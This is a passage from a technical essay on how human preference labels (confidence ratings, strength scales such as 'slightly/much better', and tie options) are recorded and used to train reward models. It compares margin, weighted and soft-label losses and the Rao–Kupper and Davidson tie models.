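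Calibration checks can be misleading if the researcher picks the pairs after seeing the splits. With $\tau = 3$, an ideal evaluator of the close pair is 75% sure on average but right only 60% of the time, because the gap is smaller than they expected. Across many pairs whose gaps vary as the evaluator expected, their confidence would match their accuracy. A researcher who looked only at pairs with 60–40 splits and lowered everyone's confidence to 60% would be correcting a mismatch created by their own choice of pairs.

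### Personal use of the scale

People also use rating scales differently. On a scale from 1 to 5, one evaluator may rate their confidence in any ordinary choice as 4, while another rates it as 2. If only one evaluator sees each pair, the rating may depend more on the evaluator than on the pair.

Comparing ratings within one person avoids much of this. De Martino and colleagues compared each participant's more confident choices with their own less confident ones, so it didn't matter whether someone's ratings were high overall. This works only if people use enough of the scale, and the researchers dropped one participant whose ratings varied too little.

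With many evaluators, a researcher could adjust each person's ratings by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. But this can remove real differences in confidence as well as differences in how people use the scale. If one evaluator gets all the questions about rare drugs and another gets all the questions about painkillers, the first should be less confident on average, and the adjustment would hide that difference. Assigning pairs to evaluators at random prevents this.

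### A music dataset with confidence ratings

*CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a preference dataset for AI-generated music that includes confidence ratings. Thirty-one annotators compared 4,027 pairs of clips, each pair made from a single prompt that could include a description, lyrics or a reference recording. For each pair, they chose which clip followed the prompt better and which was better as music. They could not call a tie on either question, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

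The instructions gave confidence a different meaning for each question. For following the prompt, a 5 meant that one clip met all the main requirements and the other failed. A 3, the default, meant a noticeable leaning towards one clip. A 1 meant that the prompt was highly ambiguous or that the clips were indistinguishable in how well they followed it. The lowest rating therefore covers both evaluators who can't tell what the prompt asks for and evaluators who understand it and find the clips equally good at following it. For musical quality, confidence was meant to reflect the perceived "quality gap" between the clips, which makes it closer to a strength rating.

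Annotators chose the same clip on both questions in 82% of their votes, and were more confident when they did:

| Votes | Average confidence, following the prompt | Average confidence, musical quality |
|---|---|---|
| Same clip won both questions (3,309) | 3.67 | 3.73 |
| Different clips won (718) | 3.17 | 3.31 |

Ma and colleagues suggest that votes naming different winners on the two questions are often ambiguous cases or trade-offs. A trade-off by itself shouldn't lower confidence, because a clip can clearly follow the prompt better and clearly sound worse. The instructions told annotators to keep the two questions apart, but annotators may not have fully done so. The lower ratings could also come from clips that are nearly equal. The clip that follows the prompt better usually sounds better too, so annotators are more likely to name different winners when the clips are nearly equal on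 one question.

Annotators judged all 500 pairs in the test set again, and the new choices matched the original labels about 75% of the time on each question. If matches were much more common where the original annotator had given a confidence rating of 4 or 5, the ratings would at least predict whether others agree. They would still not show whether a low rating meant that the options were nearly equal or that the annotator was unsure, since either can make people disagree.

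The written comments may be more useful for finding out why an annotator gave a 1. Annotators explained their votes in one to three sentences, citing what they could hear. One might write that the prompt made no sense, and another that both clips had the saxophone the prompt asked for. The reward model learns from neither the comments nor the ratings, because Ma and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry loss for these pairs, which takes only the winner.

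## Scales that ask how much better one response is

Developers who want to know more than which response is better usually ask evaluators for a strength rating, such as "slightly better" or "much better". In principle, these ratings could separate the close pair from the unclear pair, since their value gaps differ by a factor of ten. Whether they do depends on the wording of the scale and on how the ratings are used in training.

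### What each step records

With one of the first scales, Stiennon and colleagues had labelers rate, on nine points, how confident they were that one summary was better than the other, rather than how much better it was. Someone who found two summaries nearly equal and someone who couldn't tell which was better would both answer near the middle. The researchers used the ratings mainly for quality control. For each labeler, they found a confidence level above which they expected the labels to match the researchers' own 80% of the time, and they compared reward models only on labels above that level. Less confident labels improved the reward model less than confident ones did, but keeping them in training was still better than leaving them out.

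In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers for Anthropic chose between two responses and could also indicate how strongly they preferred one. The researchers dropped every comparison with the weakest preference strength and weighted the rest equally. They didn't expect crowdworkers to check many facts, and found that people often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. A strong preference in such data could therefore easily be for a false answer.

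Meta's annotators for *Llama 2* (2023) also had to choose a response, then rate it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/ unsure". The lowest rating explicitly covers both near-equality and doubt. Its share grew during the project, which *Llama 2* attributes to better models producing pairs of equally good responses. But Meta also asked annotators to write more complex prompts over time, so some of the growth could have come from answers being harder to judge.

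The next version of the scale had no "unsure" option. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the lowest step for Llama 3 was "marginally better", and that training treated the top two steps as the same and discarded the other two.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) gave annotators three steps in each direction: "slightly better", "better" and "much better". Annotators could reject both responses as invalid, but they could not call them equally good. The guidelines define the steps mostly by how the responses differ. A correct answer is "much better" than an incorrect one. "Slightly better" is for minor differences and matters of personal preference, so even an annotator who firmly prefers brief answers might have to choose "slightly better". The guidelines also tell annotators to prefer the shorter answer if everything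 else is equal, which turns a tie into a slight preference for brevity.

These guidelines barely account for annotators who remain unsure of the facts. Annotators were supposed to search the internet when unsure whether an answer was correct, and they could skip tasks they were unable to rate. An annotator who has searched and is only 60% confident in one drug dose should presumably still mark that answer "much better".

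*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used a five-point scale for which answer people would prefer to receive, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". The table shows where evaluators of the two pairs would probably fall on each scale, if those comparing the drug answers know they are unsure.

| Scale | Close pair | Unclear pair |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Near the middle | Near the middle |
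| *Llama 2* | "Slightly better" or "negligibly better/ unsure" | "Negligibly better/ unsure" |
| Wang and colleagues | "Slightly better" | "Much better", or skip the task |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | "Slightly better" or "about the same" | No step fits well |

Some researchers ask people for amounts instead of words such as "slightly" and "much". *ResponseRank* describes a slider by Wilde and colleagues that runs from −1 to 1, where the distance from zero should be proportional to the difference in reward. Papadimitriou and Brown have people sort items into tiers such as "good", "acceptable" and "dangerous", and then state how the gaps between tiers compare. For example, someone might say the step from acceptable to dangerous is twice as large as the step from good to acceptable. "Slightly" and "much" don't provide a ratio, so developers who use them have to choose the numbers themselves.

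Processing can also remove information about how strong each preference was before training starts. HelpSteer2-Preference averages the three most similar ratings for each pair, as HelpSteer3-Preference does. If three annotators split two to one on the summaries, each finding their choice slightly better, the average rounds to zero and the pair is dropped. HelpSteer2-Preference also drops pairs where those three ratings span more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3. If the annotators split two to one on the drug answers, each finding their choice much better, the ratings are 3, 3 and −3, so that pair is dropped too. If each annotator had a 60% chance of preferring one response and a 40% chance of preferring the other, each pair would be dropped 72% of the time.

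With five annotators, the majority's three ratings always agree, so both pairs stay in the training data with their different preference strengths. But the majority picks the wrong drug answer 32% of the time, and the reward model then learns that the wrong dose is "much better".

### Three ways to train on a strength rating

Write $d$ for the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the other, and $m$ for a number that stands for the strength rating. Wang and colleagues set $m$ to 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A required gap, which *Llama 2* introduced as a "margin", subtracts this number inside the usual loss:

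$$L_{\text{gap}} = -\log \sigma(d - m).$$

A weight multiplies the loss instead:

$$L_{\text{weight}} = -m \log \sigma(d).$$

A weight of 3 has the same effect as including the comparison three times. Wang and colleagues proposed this version and called it scaled Bradley–Terry.

A soft label converts the rating into a probability $q$:

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -q \log \sigma(d) - (1-q) \log \sigma(-d).$$

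Liu and colleagues suggest a label of 0.75 for "slightly better". Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes a reward model trained on soft labels, some of them based on the strength of human preferences. The most trusted pairs got a label of 0.999, and trusted ties got 0.5. If the model fit these labels exactly, the reward gaps would be 6.9 and 0.

The table compares how strongly each of the three methods pushes the two rewards apart (the slope of the loss with its sign reversed) in response to a single "slightly better" label, depending on the gap the reward model already predicts.

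| Current reward gap | Required gap of 1 | Weight of 1 | Soft label of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.05 | −0.20 |

The weight of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so it matters only in comparison with the larger weights on stronger preferences. The required gap pushes the rewards apart harder than the ordinary loss, even though the label is the weakest on the scale. This push continues after the gap reaches 1, so the gap isn't a strict requirement. Only the soft label stops pushing the rewards apart, at a gap of $\ln 3$ (about 1.10), where the model predicts that 75% of people would choose the preferred response, and it pulls them back together if the gap grows larger.

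### Strength as value or as probability

The differences matter more when several labels for the same pair conflict. Suppose everyone who judges the summaries calls their choice "slightly better", and everyone who judges the drug answers calls their choice "much better". Both pairs split 60–40. We can also add a pair on which 60% of people find A slightly better and 40% find B much better, as with the college answers where a minority badly needed to hear about the Pell Grant. With a soft label of 1 for "much better", a reward model that could fit each pair exactly would end up with these gaps in favour of A:

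| Labels | Ordinary loss | Required gap | Weight | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pair, all "slightly better" | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Unclear pair, all "much better" | 0.41 | 2.32 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 60% A "slightly", 40% B "much" | 0.41 | 0.40 | −0.69 | −0.20 |

The required gap separates the close pair from the unclear pair most clearly, because it adds the strength rating directly to the difference in scores. In effect, it treats the strength of a preference as a difference in value, so the reward gap no longer predicts choices. A gap of 2.32 would normally mean a 91–9 split, but the drug answers split 60–40. By contrast, the Anthropic researchers found that reward models trained on their helpfulness comparisons, without strength information, very accurately predicted how often people would choose each response.

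The ratio of 2.32 to 0.73 comes largely from the choice of 3 and 1 for the two labels, so it also doesn't measure how much more the drug answers differ. *Llama 2* tested one version with required gaps of 1/3, 2/3 and 1 and another with gaps three times as large, and the annotators' answers gave no reason to prefer either. In both versions the required gap for "negligibly better/ unsure" was zero, so an annotator who was unsure about a drug dose would have the same effect on training as one who saw no difference.

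Weights make no difference when every label for a pair has the same strength, because multiplying all the labels by 3 leaves their balance unchanged. They matter when strengths differ within a pair. In the bottom row, the 40 strong labels count as 120 and outweigh the 60 weak ones, so B gets the higher reward. The required gap does not have this effect, because the push from one label can never exceed 1, however large the gap is.

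A soft label treats the strength of a preference as a probability. It gives the summaries a reward gap of 0.20, which predicts a 55–45 split instead of the actual 60–40. The error gets larger when people agree. If everyone finds one summary slightly better, the soft label of 0.75 makes the reward model predict that a quarter of people would choose the other one.

### When a graded answer can stand for a probability

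Liu and colleagues state the assumption that would justify soft labels. Let $z$ be the share of the population that thinks A is better, and let $Z$ be the number assigned to a randomly chosen annotator's answer. The assumption is that

$$E[Z] = z,$$

so individual labels may be far off, but they average out to the right share. If the only answers are 1 for A and 0 for B, this is the usual assumption about binary labels, and a random sample of truthful annotators satisfies it automatically.

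When a scale has more than two answers, the assumption also requires the average answer to equal the share of evaluators who prefer the response. In the divided pair, evaluators are sure of their preferences, so 60% answer 1 and 40% answer 0, and the average is 0.6. In the close pair, 60% answer 0.75 and 40% answer 0.25, so the average is 0.55 even though the share is still 0.6. The assumption fails whenever people use "slightly better" to describe a small difference and the share who prefer that response isn't close to the number assigned to that answer.

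Liu and colleagues compare their assumption to the wisdom of the crowd, citing Francis Galton's report of a competition to guess the weight of an ox. The 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight. But the competitors were all trying to estimate the weight, while annotators who answer "slightly better" are usually describing two responses and may never have thought about how many other people would agree.

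For this reason, Liu and colleagues propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would think the response is better. This would make the numbers meaningful, but the rating would become a forecast of other people's choices rather than a measure of how much better the response is. A tiny improvement and the correction of a dangerous dose should both get 100% if everyone notices them. The forecasts may also be biased, because people who half remember a leaflet probably expect others to remember the same thing.

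If the assumption holds, finer labels help because they contain less random variation. A binary label for a 60–40 pair is 1 or 0, with a variance of 0.24, while a label of exactly 0.6 has no variance. Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels with the same average never make it easier for a model to fit random noise than binary labels do.

They tested this by having a large existing reward model label the training data for two small language models. The table shows how accurate the resulting reward models were on RewardBench, a collection of comparisons from different data.

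| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Graded labels gave substantial gains over binary labels, though the gains were less than one percentage point on comparisons from the same source as the training data. The experiment drew the labels at random in a way that made their average correct, so the assumption that they are unbiased was true by construction. It shows what unbiased graded labels could achieve, but it couldn't test whether people's answers to a "slightly better" question are unbiased.

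### How much the strength ratings helped

Wang and colleagues compared the ordinary loss, the required gap and the weight on human ratings. They trained models with each on the same 6,766 pairs, starting from either the language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct or a reward model they had already trained on helpfulness scores. That reward model scored 93.0 on RewardBench before any further training.

| Loss | Starting from the language model | Starting from the reward model |
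|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Required gap | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weight | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The weight did best both times, beating the ordinary loss by 1.2 points in one case and 1.0 in the other. These differences are small. Removing 42 training prompts that partly overlapped with RewardBench lowered the best score in the table from 93.7 to 93.3. Wang and colleagues also used RewardBench scores to choose among several saved versions of each model, so some of the differences could be luck.

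The advantage was even less clear when they used the three losses to train language models directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the model trained with the ordinary loss scored 52.8, the one trained with the required gap scored 52.6, and the one trained with the weight scored 52.9, each with a margin of error of nearly 3 points.

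Wang and colleagues suggest a reason the required gap did worse on RewardBench than the weight. If a reward model predicts a gap of 1 for a pair labelled "much better", it has picked the right winner, but the required-gap loss is still 2.13, compared with 0.94 for the weighted loss. They worry that such a high loss could move the model away from a correct prediction. The loss can't do this through that pair alone, because it always pushes the pair's gap further in the right direction, so any harm would have to come through other pairs that share the same network.

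In the *Llama 2* experiments, required gaps helped a little, mainly on pairs with strong preferences. This table gives the percentage of pairs on which the reward model agreed with the annotator.

| Strength rating | No required gap | Small gaps | Large gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| Better | 66.9 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Slightly better | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Negligibly better/ unsure | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.3 |
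| Average | 62.5 | 63.0 | 62.9 |

The required gaps also pushed rewards towards two extremes, and larger gaps had a stronger effect. We would expect this from the worked example, since each required gap makes the reward difference larger than the split alone would justify. *Llama 2* warns that the reinforcement learning step can be sensitive to such changes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the developers of Llama 3 dropped the required gap because its benefit shrank as they scaled up, and that using strength ratings in training has not become standard practice.

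A required gap and a soft label can also work together. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) calculated the strength of each preference and looked separately at the pairs with strong preferences. For those pairs, a required gap alone helped only slightly, because the two responses already differed a lot. Soft labels kept the reward model from fitting the pairs too quickly, and using both worked particularly well.

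### Do people repeat their strong preferences?

If "slightly better" marks a judgement that could easily have gone the other way, people should change their minds more often about those pairs. In the three-day retest for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants preferred the same response 68.0% of the time overall. By original strength, the results were:

| Original answer | Same response preferred again | Share |
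|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |

The difference of 15 percentage points is in the expected direction, but it could well be chance. Its standard error is about 11 points even if we treat the 75 comparisons as independent, and they aren't quite, since only ten people made them. One or two inconsistent participants could have produced much of the difference.

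The scale itself may also explain part of it. Moving one step from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as a failure to repeat the preference, so some participants may have barely changed their opinion. Perhaps more surprisingly, participants failed to repeat about a quarter of their strong preferences.

Because the slight preferences were less consistent, the researchers kept only the 291 "much better" pairs, out of 673 preferences, for their reward model. That is a lot of data to discard on the evidence of 29 repeated comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues had found that less confident labels were still worth including, although confidence is a different rating from strength and their dataset was far larger.

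### Value or reliability

The retest suggests that strength ratings may help simply because they mark which labels are reliable. RewardBench accuracy can't rule this out, because it measures only whether the better response gets the higher reward. A reward model that gave the summaries a gap of 0.25 and the drug answers a gap of 2.5 would be as accurate as one that gave both a gap of 0.405.

Reliability alone could justify the weights in HelpSteer2-Preference. When independent votes differ in reliability, the best weight for each vote is the log-odds that it is right. Suppose "slightly better" labels are right about which response is better two thirds of the time (odds of 2 to 1), and "much better" labels are right eight times out of nine (odds of 8 to 1). The best weights are then $\ln 2$ and $\ln 8$, in the ratio 1 to 3. A developer who cared only about reliability would choose the same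 weights as one who thought "much better" meant three times as much value as "slightly better".

Wang and colleagues mention reliability as a side benefit of the weights, since annotators make more errors when a preference is slight. Their data may contain an example of such errors. Annotators found the second response slightly better in 18.5% of tasks and the first slightly better in 14.8%, and this difference accounts for most of the overall preference for the second response. The second response may have come from a stronger model more often, but annotators may also favour whichever response they read last, and that habit would matter most when they see little difference.

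Still, the ratings probably contain some information about value. The guidelines define "much better" by what is wrong with the other response, and the ratings correlate at 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' helpfulness scores. The correlation is weaker support than it seems, because annotators scored both responses in the same task just before comparing them and may have based the strength rating on those scores. It also doesn't show that an annotator who calls a drug answer "much better" has picked the right one.

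A more direct test would replace the strength ratings with weights based only on how often people repeat each kind of judgement or agree with each other on it. If a reward model trained with those weights were just as accurate, the strength ratings would have helped by marking reliable labels. To find out whether the ratings also measure how much better one response is, researchers could look at pairs on which everyone chooses the same response every time, so that differences in reliability can't affect the result. They could then check whether the pairs rated "much better" differ more than the pairs rated "slightly better" by some outside standard, such as what happened to people who followed each answer.

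## What a tie option records

Some interfaces let evaluators answer that neither response wins. This spares them from guessing, but they may choose a tie for four reasons. If two answers both give the right drug dose and explain it equally well, they are equally good. If both give a wrong dose, they may be equally bad. If two summaries differ by a single date, an evaluator may think the difference is too small to matter. An evaluator who can't check the dose may be unable to tell which drug answer is better.

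The value gap between two options is zero when they are equally good or equally bad, and close to zero when the difference is too small to matter. But when an evaluator can't tell which option is better, the gap may be any size. For the unclear pair, it is 2.5.

### How interfaces word the tie

An early experiment on training from human comparisons had separate buttons for ties and for comparisons the evaluator couldn't judge. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. Contractors clicked "tie" if the clips looked about the same, and "can't tell" if they didn't understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. For a task where a pendulum was supposed to point upwards, the instructions warned of many ties when it had fallen and many "can't tells"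 when it was off the side of the screen.

Christiano and colleagues stored a tie as a soft label of 0.5 and left "can't tell" comparisons out of the database. Training on a tie therefore pushes the two rewards toward being equal, while a "can't tell" answer has no effect. The paper calls the discarded pairs incomparable, but this means only that a contractor couldn't compare them, and one may still have been better.

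This treatment can make a large difference. In the version of the drug example where a fifth of the evaluators can check the dose and the rest toss coins, the split is 60–40. If the coin tossers press "can't tell" instead, 20 labels remain, all for the right answer. If they press "tie", each of the 80 ties counts as half a win for A. That adds 40 to A's 20 wins, so the result is 60–40 again. Leaving out doubtful answers wouldn't help with evaluators who trust an outdated leaflet, because they don't doubt their answers.

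Even with separate buttons for "tie" and "can't tell", the responses probably mixed the two meanings. The Atari instructions asked contractors to avoid "can't tell" unless they were truly confused, so someone with milder doubts may have clicked "tie" or guessed. Some instructions also had contractors choose between options that were nearly tied. If two hopping robots were roughly tied on moving to the right, contractors were supposed to prefer the one whose centre was higher.

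Other interfaces have only one tie button. In chatbot arenas, people ask a question, read answers from two anonymous language models, and pick a winner or declare a draw (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*). In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), experts on Chinese painting compared two paintings at a time and chose "A wins", "Tie" or "B wins". In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024), language models compared the outputs of two trained systems and could answer that "Both" or "Neither" was more helpful. The table shows which answer an evaluator would probably give for each reason.

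| Interface | Equally good | Equally bad | Too small to matter | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Tie | Tie | Tie | Can't tell |
| Tang and colleagues | Draw | Draw | Draw | Draw |
| Zhao and colleagues | Tie | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Liu, Ge and Zhu | Both | Neither | Both or Neither | No answer fits |

Separating "both" from "neither" helps a developer, who would want to replace two bad answers but not two good ones. The distinction doesn't affect a loss that depends only on reward gaps, because the gap is zero in either case.

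### Two models with ties

The statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model to ties in 1967, and Roger Davidson published another extension in 1970, long before anyone trained reward models. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain the reasoning behind both in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*.

Rao and Kupper argued that judges can't express a real preference if their perception isn't sharp enough to detect a small difference. In their model, a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold $\alpha$. With $d = r_A - r_B$,

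$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(d - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{B wins}) = \sigma(-d - \alpha),$$

and the rest of the probability goes to a tie. A threshold of zero gives back the Bradley–Terry model.

Davidson started from a principle of the psychologist Duncan Luce, the choice axiom. It requires the ratio of A's wins to B's wins to equal the ratio of their strengths, $e^{r_A}$ to $e^{r_B}$. The Rao–Kupper model breaks this rule. Davidson kept it, and added that the probability of a tie should be proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning. This gives

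$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + 2\nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + 2\nu},$$

where $\nu$ controls how common ties are.

Suppose 100 evaluators compare A and B, and 36 choose A, 24 choose B and 40 press "tie". In the Davidson model, the ratio of wins gives the score difference directly, as $\ln(36/24) = 0.41$. The tie parameter follows from $2\nu = 40/\sqrt{36 \times 24} = 1.36$, so $\nu = 0.68$. (Papers differ on whether to write the factor of 2. Zhao and colleagues leave it out, so their $\nu$ would be 1.36 for the same data.)

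In the Rao–Kupper model, A's share of 36% means that $d - \alpha = \ln(36/64) = -0.58$, and B's share of 24% means that $-d - \alpha = \ln(24/76) = -1.15$. Solving the two equations gives $d = 0.29$ and $\alpha = 0.86$.

Both models reproduce the three counts exactly, so the counts can't show which score difference is right. The models do disagree about what would happen without a tie button:

| Treatment of the 40 ties | Score difference | Predicted forced split | How the 40 would choose |
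|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.41 | 60–40 | 24 for A, 16 for B |
| Davidson | 0.41 | 60–40 | 24 for A, 16 for B |
| Rao–Kupper | 0.29 | 57–43 | 21 for A, 19 for B |
| Half-and-half labels | 0.24 | 56–44 | 20 for A, 20 for B |

The Davidson prediction assumes that Luce's rule still holds when the tie button is removed. The Rao–Kupper prediction assumes that people who have to choose go with whatever small difference they perceive. A researcher could test these assumptions by asking people who pressed "tie" to choose anyway. About 200 such answers would separate the two predictions by two standard errors.

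Liu, Ge and Zhu consider what happens if the Rao–Kupper model is right about ties, but people who have to choose break them at random. They prove that an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to the forced choices then underestimates every gap that isn't zero. With the numbers above, the true gap would be 0.29 and the fitted gap 0.24. The shortfall can never exceed

$$\ln\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}, \qquad \theta = e^{\alpha},$$

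which is 0.33 here, and 0.96 for $\theta = 5$, the value they use in most of their experiments. The result depends on the random tie-breaking, though. If people acted on differences below the threshold when forced to, the Bradley–Terry fit would recover the 0.29.

### How doubt becomes closeness

In the usual tie models, each pair has its own score difference, but all pairs share a single $\alpha$ or $\nu$. A tie is most likely when the score difference is zero and becomes less likely as the difference grows. So if evaluators press "tie" unusually often on one pair, the model can fit those ties only by giving the two options closer scores.

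To see how much this matters, suppose the pair with 40 ties is typical of its dataset, so that $\nu$ is 0.68 or $\alpha$ is 0.86 throughout. Three pairs then get these score differences, although the evaluators who chose a winner always favoured A by 60 to 40:

| A | B | Tie | Davidson | Rao–Kupper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 36 | 24 | 40 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 12 | 8 | 80 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

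If the bottom row is the two drug answers, 80 people have admitted that they don't know the dose, and the model scores the right and wrong doses as almost equal. If they had guessed instead, in the same 60–40 proportion, the score difference would have been at least five times as large. The Davidson model wouldn't have this problem if we fitted each pair separately, since its score difference would be 0.41 in every row, but then the ties would have no effect on the score.

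Tie shares aren't necessarily useless for telling the close pair from the unclear pair. It depends on the rule people follow when they press the button. We can calculate the shares for three possible rules from the Thurstone model and the ideal evaluator's confidence:

| An evaluator presses "tie" if | Ties, close pair | Ties, unclear pair |
|---|---|---|
| One option seems better by less than 0.5 | 37% | 4% |
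| They are less than 69% sure, with no expectation about value gaps | 37% | 37% |
| They are less than 69% sure, and expect gaps with a standard deviation of 3 | 39% | 91% |

Ties identify the close pair if evaluators choose them when the options seem nearly equal in value, but they may identify the unclear pair, or neither, if evaluators choose them when they lack confidence. Researchers can't tell from a single tie button which rule people had in mind, and different evaluators may use different ones.

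If everyone really did follow the value rule, the tie button would work like the bonus of known value. Write $t$ for the threshold, and $z_A$ and $z_B$ for the numbers that $\Phi$ turns into the shares choosing A and B. The spread and the value gap are then

$$s = \frac{-2t}{z_A + z_B}, \qquad g = \frac{s\,(z_A - z_B)}{2}.$$

In the close pair, 40% choose A and 23% choose B, so $z_A = -0.25$ and $z_B = -0.75$. With $t = 0.5$, the spread is 1 and the gap is 0.25. In the unclear pair, 58% choose A and 38% choose B, so $z_A = 0.2$ and $z_B = -0.3$, which gives a spread of 10 and a gap of 2.5. The usual tie models can't represent this difference in spread because they use one shared parameter for both pairs, while the threshold of 0.5 is half the spread for the close pair and a twentieth of it for the unclear pair.

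### Separate buttons for "about equal" and "cannot tell"

Suppose 100 people again compare each pair and split 36 to 24, with 40 choosing neither, but they now have two tie buttons, "about equal" and "cannot tell", instead of one. All 40 press "about equal" for the summaries and "cannot tell" for the drug answers. Following Christiano and colleagues, we count "about equal" as half a win for each side and leave out "cannot tell".

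| Method | Score difference, close pair | Score difference, unclear pair |
|---|---|---|
| One tie button, Davidson | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| One tie button, Rao–Kupper | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Two buttons, half-and-half labels for "about equal" only | 0.24 | 0.41 |

The two pairs now get different scores, and the drug answers are further apart. But the 0.41 comes only from the 60 people who picked one of the two answers, and it would be the same if the wrong dose were harmless. The researcher mainly gains the count of 40 "cannot tell" responses, which is a reason to show the pair to a pharmacist.

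Leaving out those answers can also distort the scores in a model with a shared tie parameter. Only the 36 wins and 24 losses remain, so the drug answers look like a pair that nobody called a tie. A Rao–Kupper model with the threshold of 0.86 would estimate a score difference of 0.67, as though all the evaluators had seen a clear difference. To avoid this, the analyst would have to model "cannot tell" as a separate kind of answer, with its own probability for each pair.

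The labels also need careful wording. Someone who has compared the two summaries thoroughly might press "cannot tell" even though they know the two are nearly equal. Someone with full knowledge of two careers may also be unable to choose between them, yet not think they are equal. Labels such as "the difference is too small to matter" and "I would need to know more to judge" would better separate nearly equal pairs from unclear ones, because they give the reason for not choosing.

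### Draws in chatbot arenas

Chatbot arenas provide a large collection of ties from real users. Tang and colleagues studied 106,000 battles between text-only models, 24,000 between models that search the web, and 30,000 between models that process images. In each of these three datasets, between 30% and 40% of the battles were draws. Arenas usually rate models with chess-style rating systems, where a draw moves the two players' ratings closer together.

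To test whether that is a good reading of draws, Tang and colleagues went through the battles in order and predicted each outcome, including draws, from the ratings so far. They did this once with the usual updates and once without updating the ratings after a draw. Skipping those updates improved accuracy for all four rating systems, with average relative gains of 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. These gains are small. Bradley–Terry accuracy on the search battles, for instance, went from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gains didn't come simply from using less data.

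To find what does predict a draw, they had GPT-4.1, a language model, rate the queries in 3,000 text battles from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for the easiest queries and 1.35 times as likely for the most objective ones. A ratio of 1.37 would raise a draw rate of 35% to 48%. The likelihood of a draw hardly changed with the gap between the two competing models' ratings until that gap was larger than in 90% of battles, and even then it was only 4% to 11% lower.

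This is good evidence that a draw doesn't mean the two models are equally capable, but the two responses may still have been equally good. A strong and a weak model will both name the capital of France correctly, and the user will rightly call it a draw. Conversely, two models with the same rating may give very different answers to a question about a drug if only one of them gets the dose right. The higher draw rate for easy queries fits the idea that many draws mean the responses were equally good.

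If many users pressed "draw" because they couldn't tell which answer was better, we might expect more draws on difficult queries, where answers are harder to check. Tang and colleagues found no significant increase. But GPT-4.1 rated how difficult the queries were, not how difficult the responses were to judge. Users who can't check an answer may also guess from its tone instead of pressing "draw". Without a separate button for "unsure", we can't tell from the arena data how many draws came from doubt.

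### People who press "tie" more often

Some people use a tie button much more often than others. For *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, 15 specialists from fine-arts academies made 45,900 judgements of pairs of paintings, covering brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. A group of five judged each of three categories of painting. Some specialists never called a tie, while one did so in 25.7% of judgements. Those who called ties more often agreed less with their group's consensus.

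Zhao and colleagues suggest that too many ties obscure real differences in quality. This could happen simply because an expert who presses "tie" in a quarter of comparisons gives less information about the order of the paintings, which makes the ranking computed from their answers noisier. The same experts may also have been less sure of their judgements, or may have had unusual taste and seen little difference between paintings that the others ranked clearly. With only 15 people, and different paintings for each group of five, the pattern is too weak to favour one explanation.

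The variation matters when only one person judges each pair. Two people could perceive the close pair identically, but one might never press "tie" while the other presses it whenever the difference seems smaller than 0.5. Per 100 judgements, the first person's choices would average about 60–40, and the second's about 40–23 with 37 ties. A tie model without a separate threshold for each evaluator, such as the Davidson model that Zhao and colleagues fitted, would attribute this difference to the summaries.

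Still, the choice of tie model may matter little for the order of the options. Zhao and colleagues scored the paintings with Davidson's model and with Elo, which counts a tie as half a win. When both methods used the same reference paintings to fix the scale, they agreed on 98.5% of pairwise decisions. The scores themselves were less stable. Without the reference paintings, the average difference between the two methods' scores rose from 0.157 to 0.282 points on a five-point scale.

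### Training language models on ties

Developers often throw tied pairs away before training. Researchers have tried to use them instead with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO defines the reward of a response as

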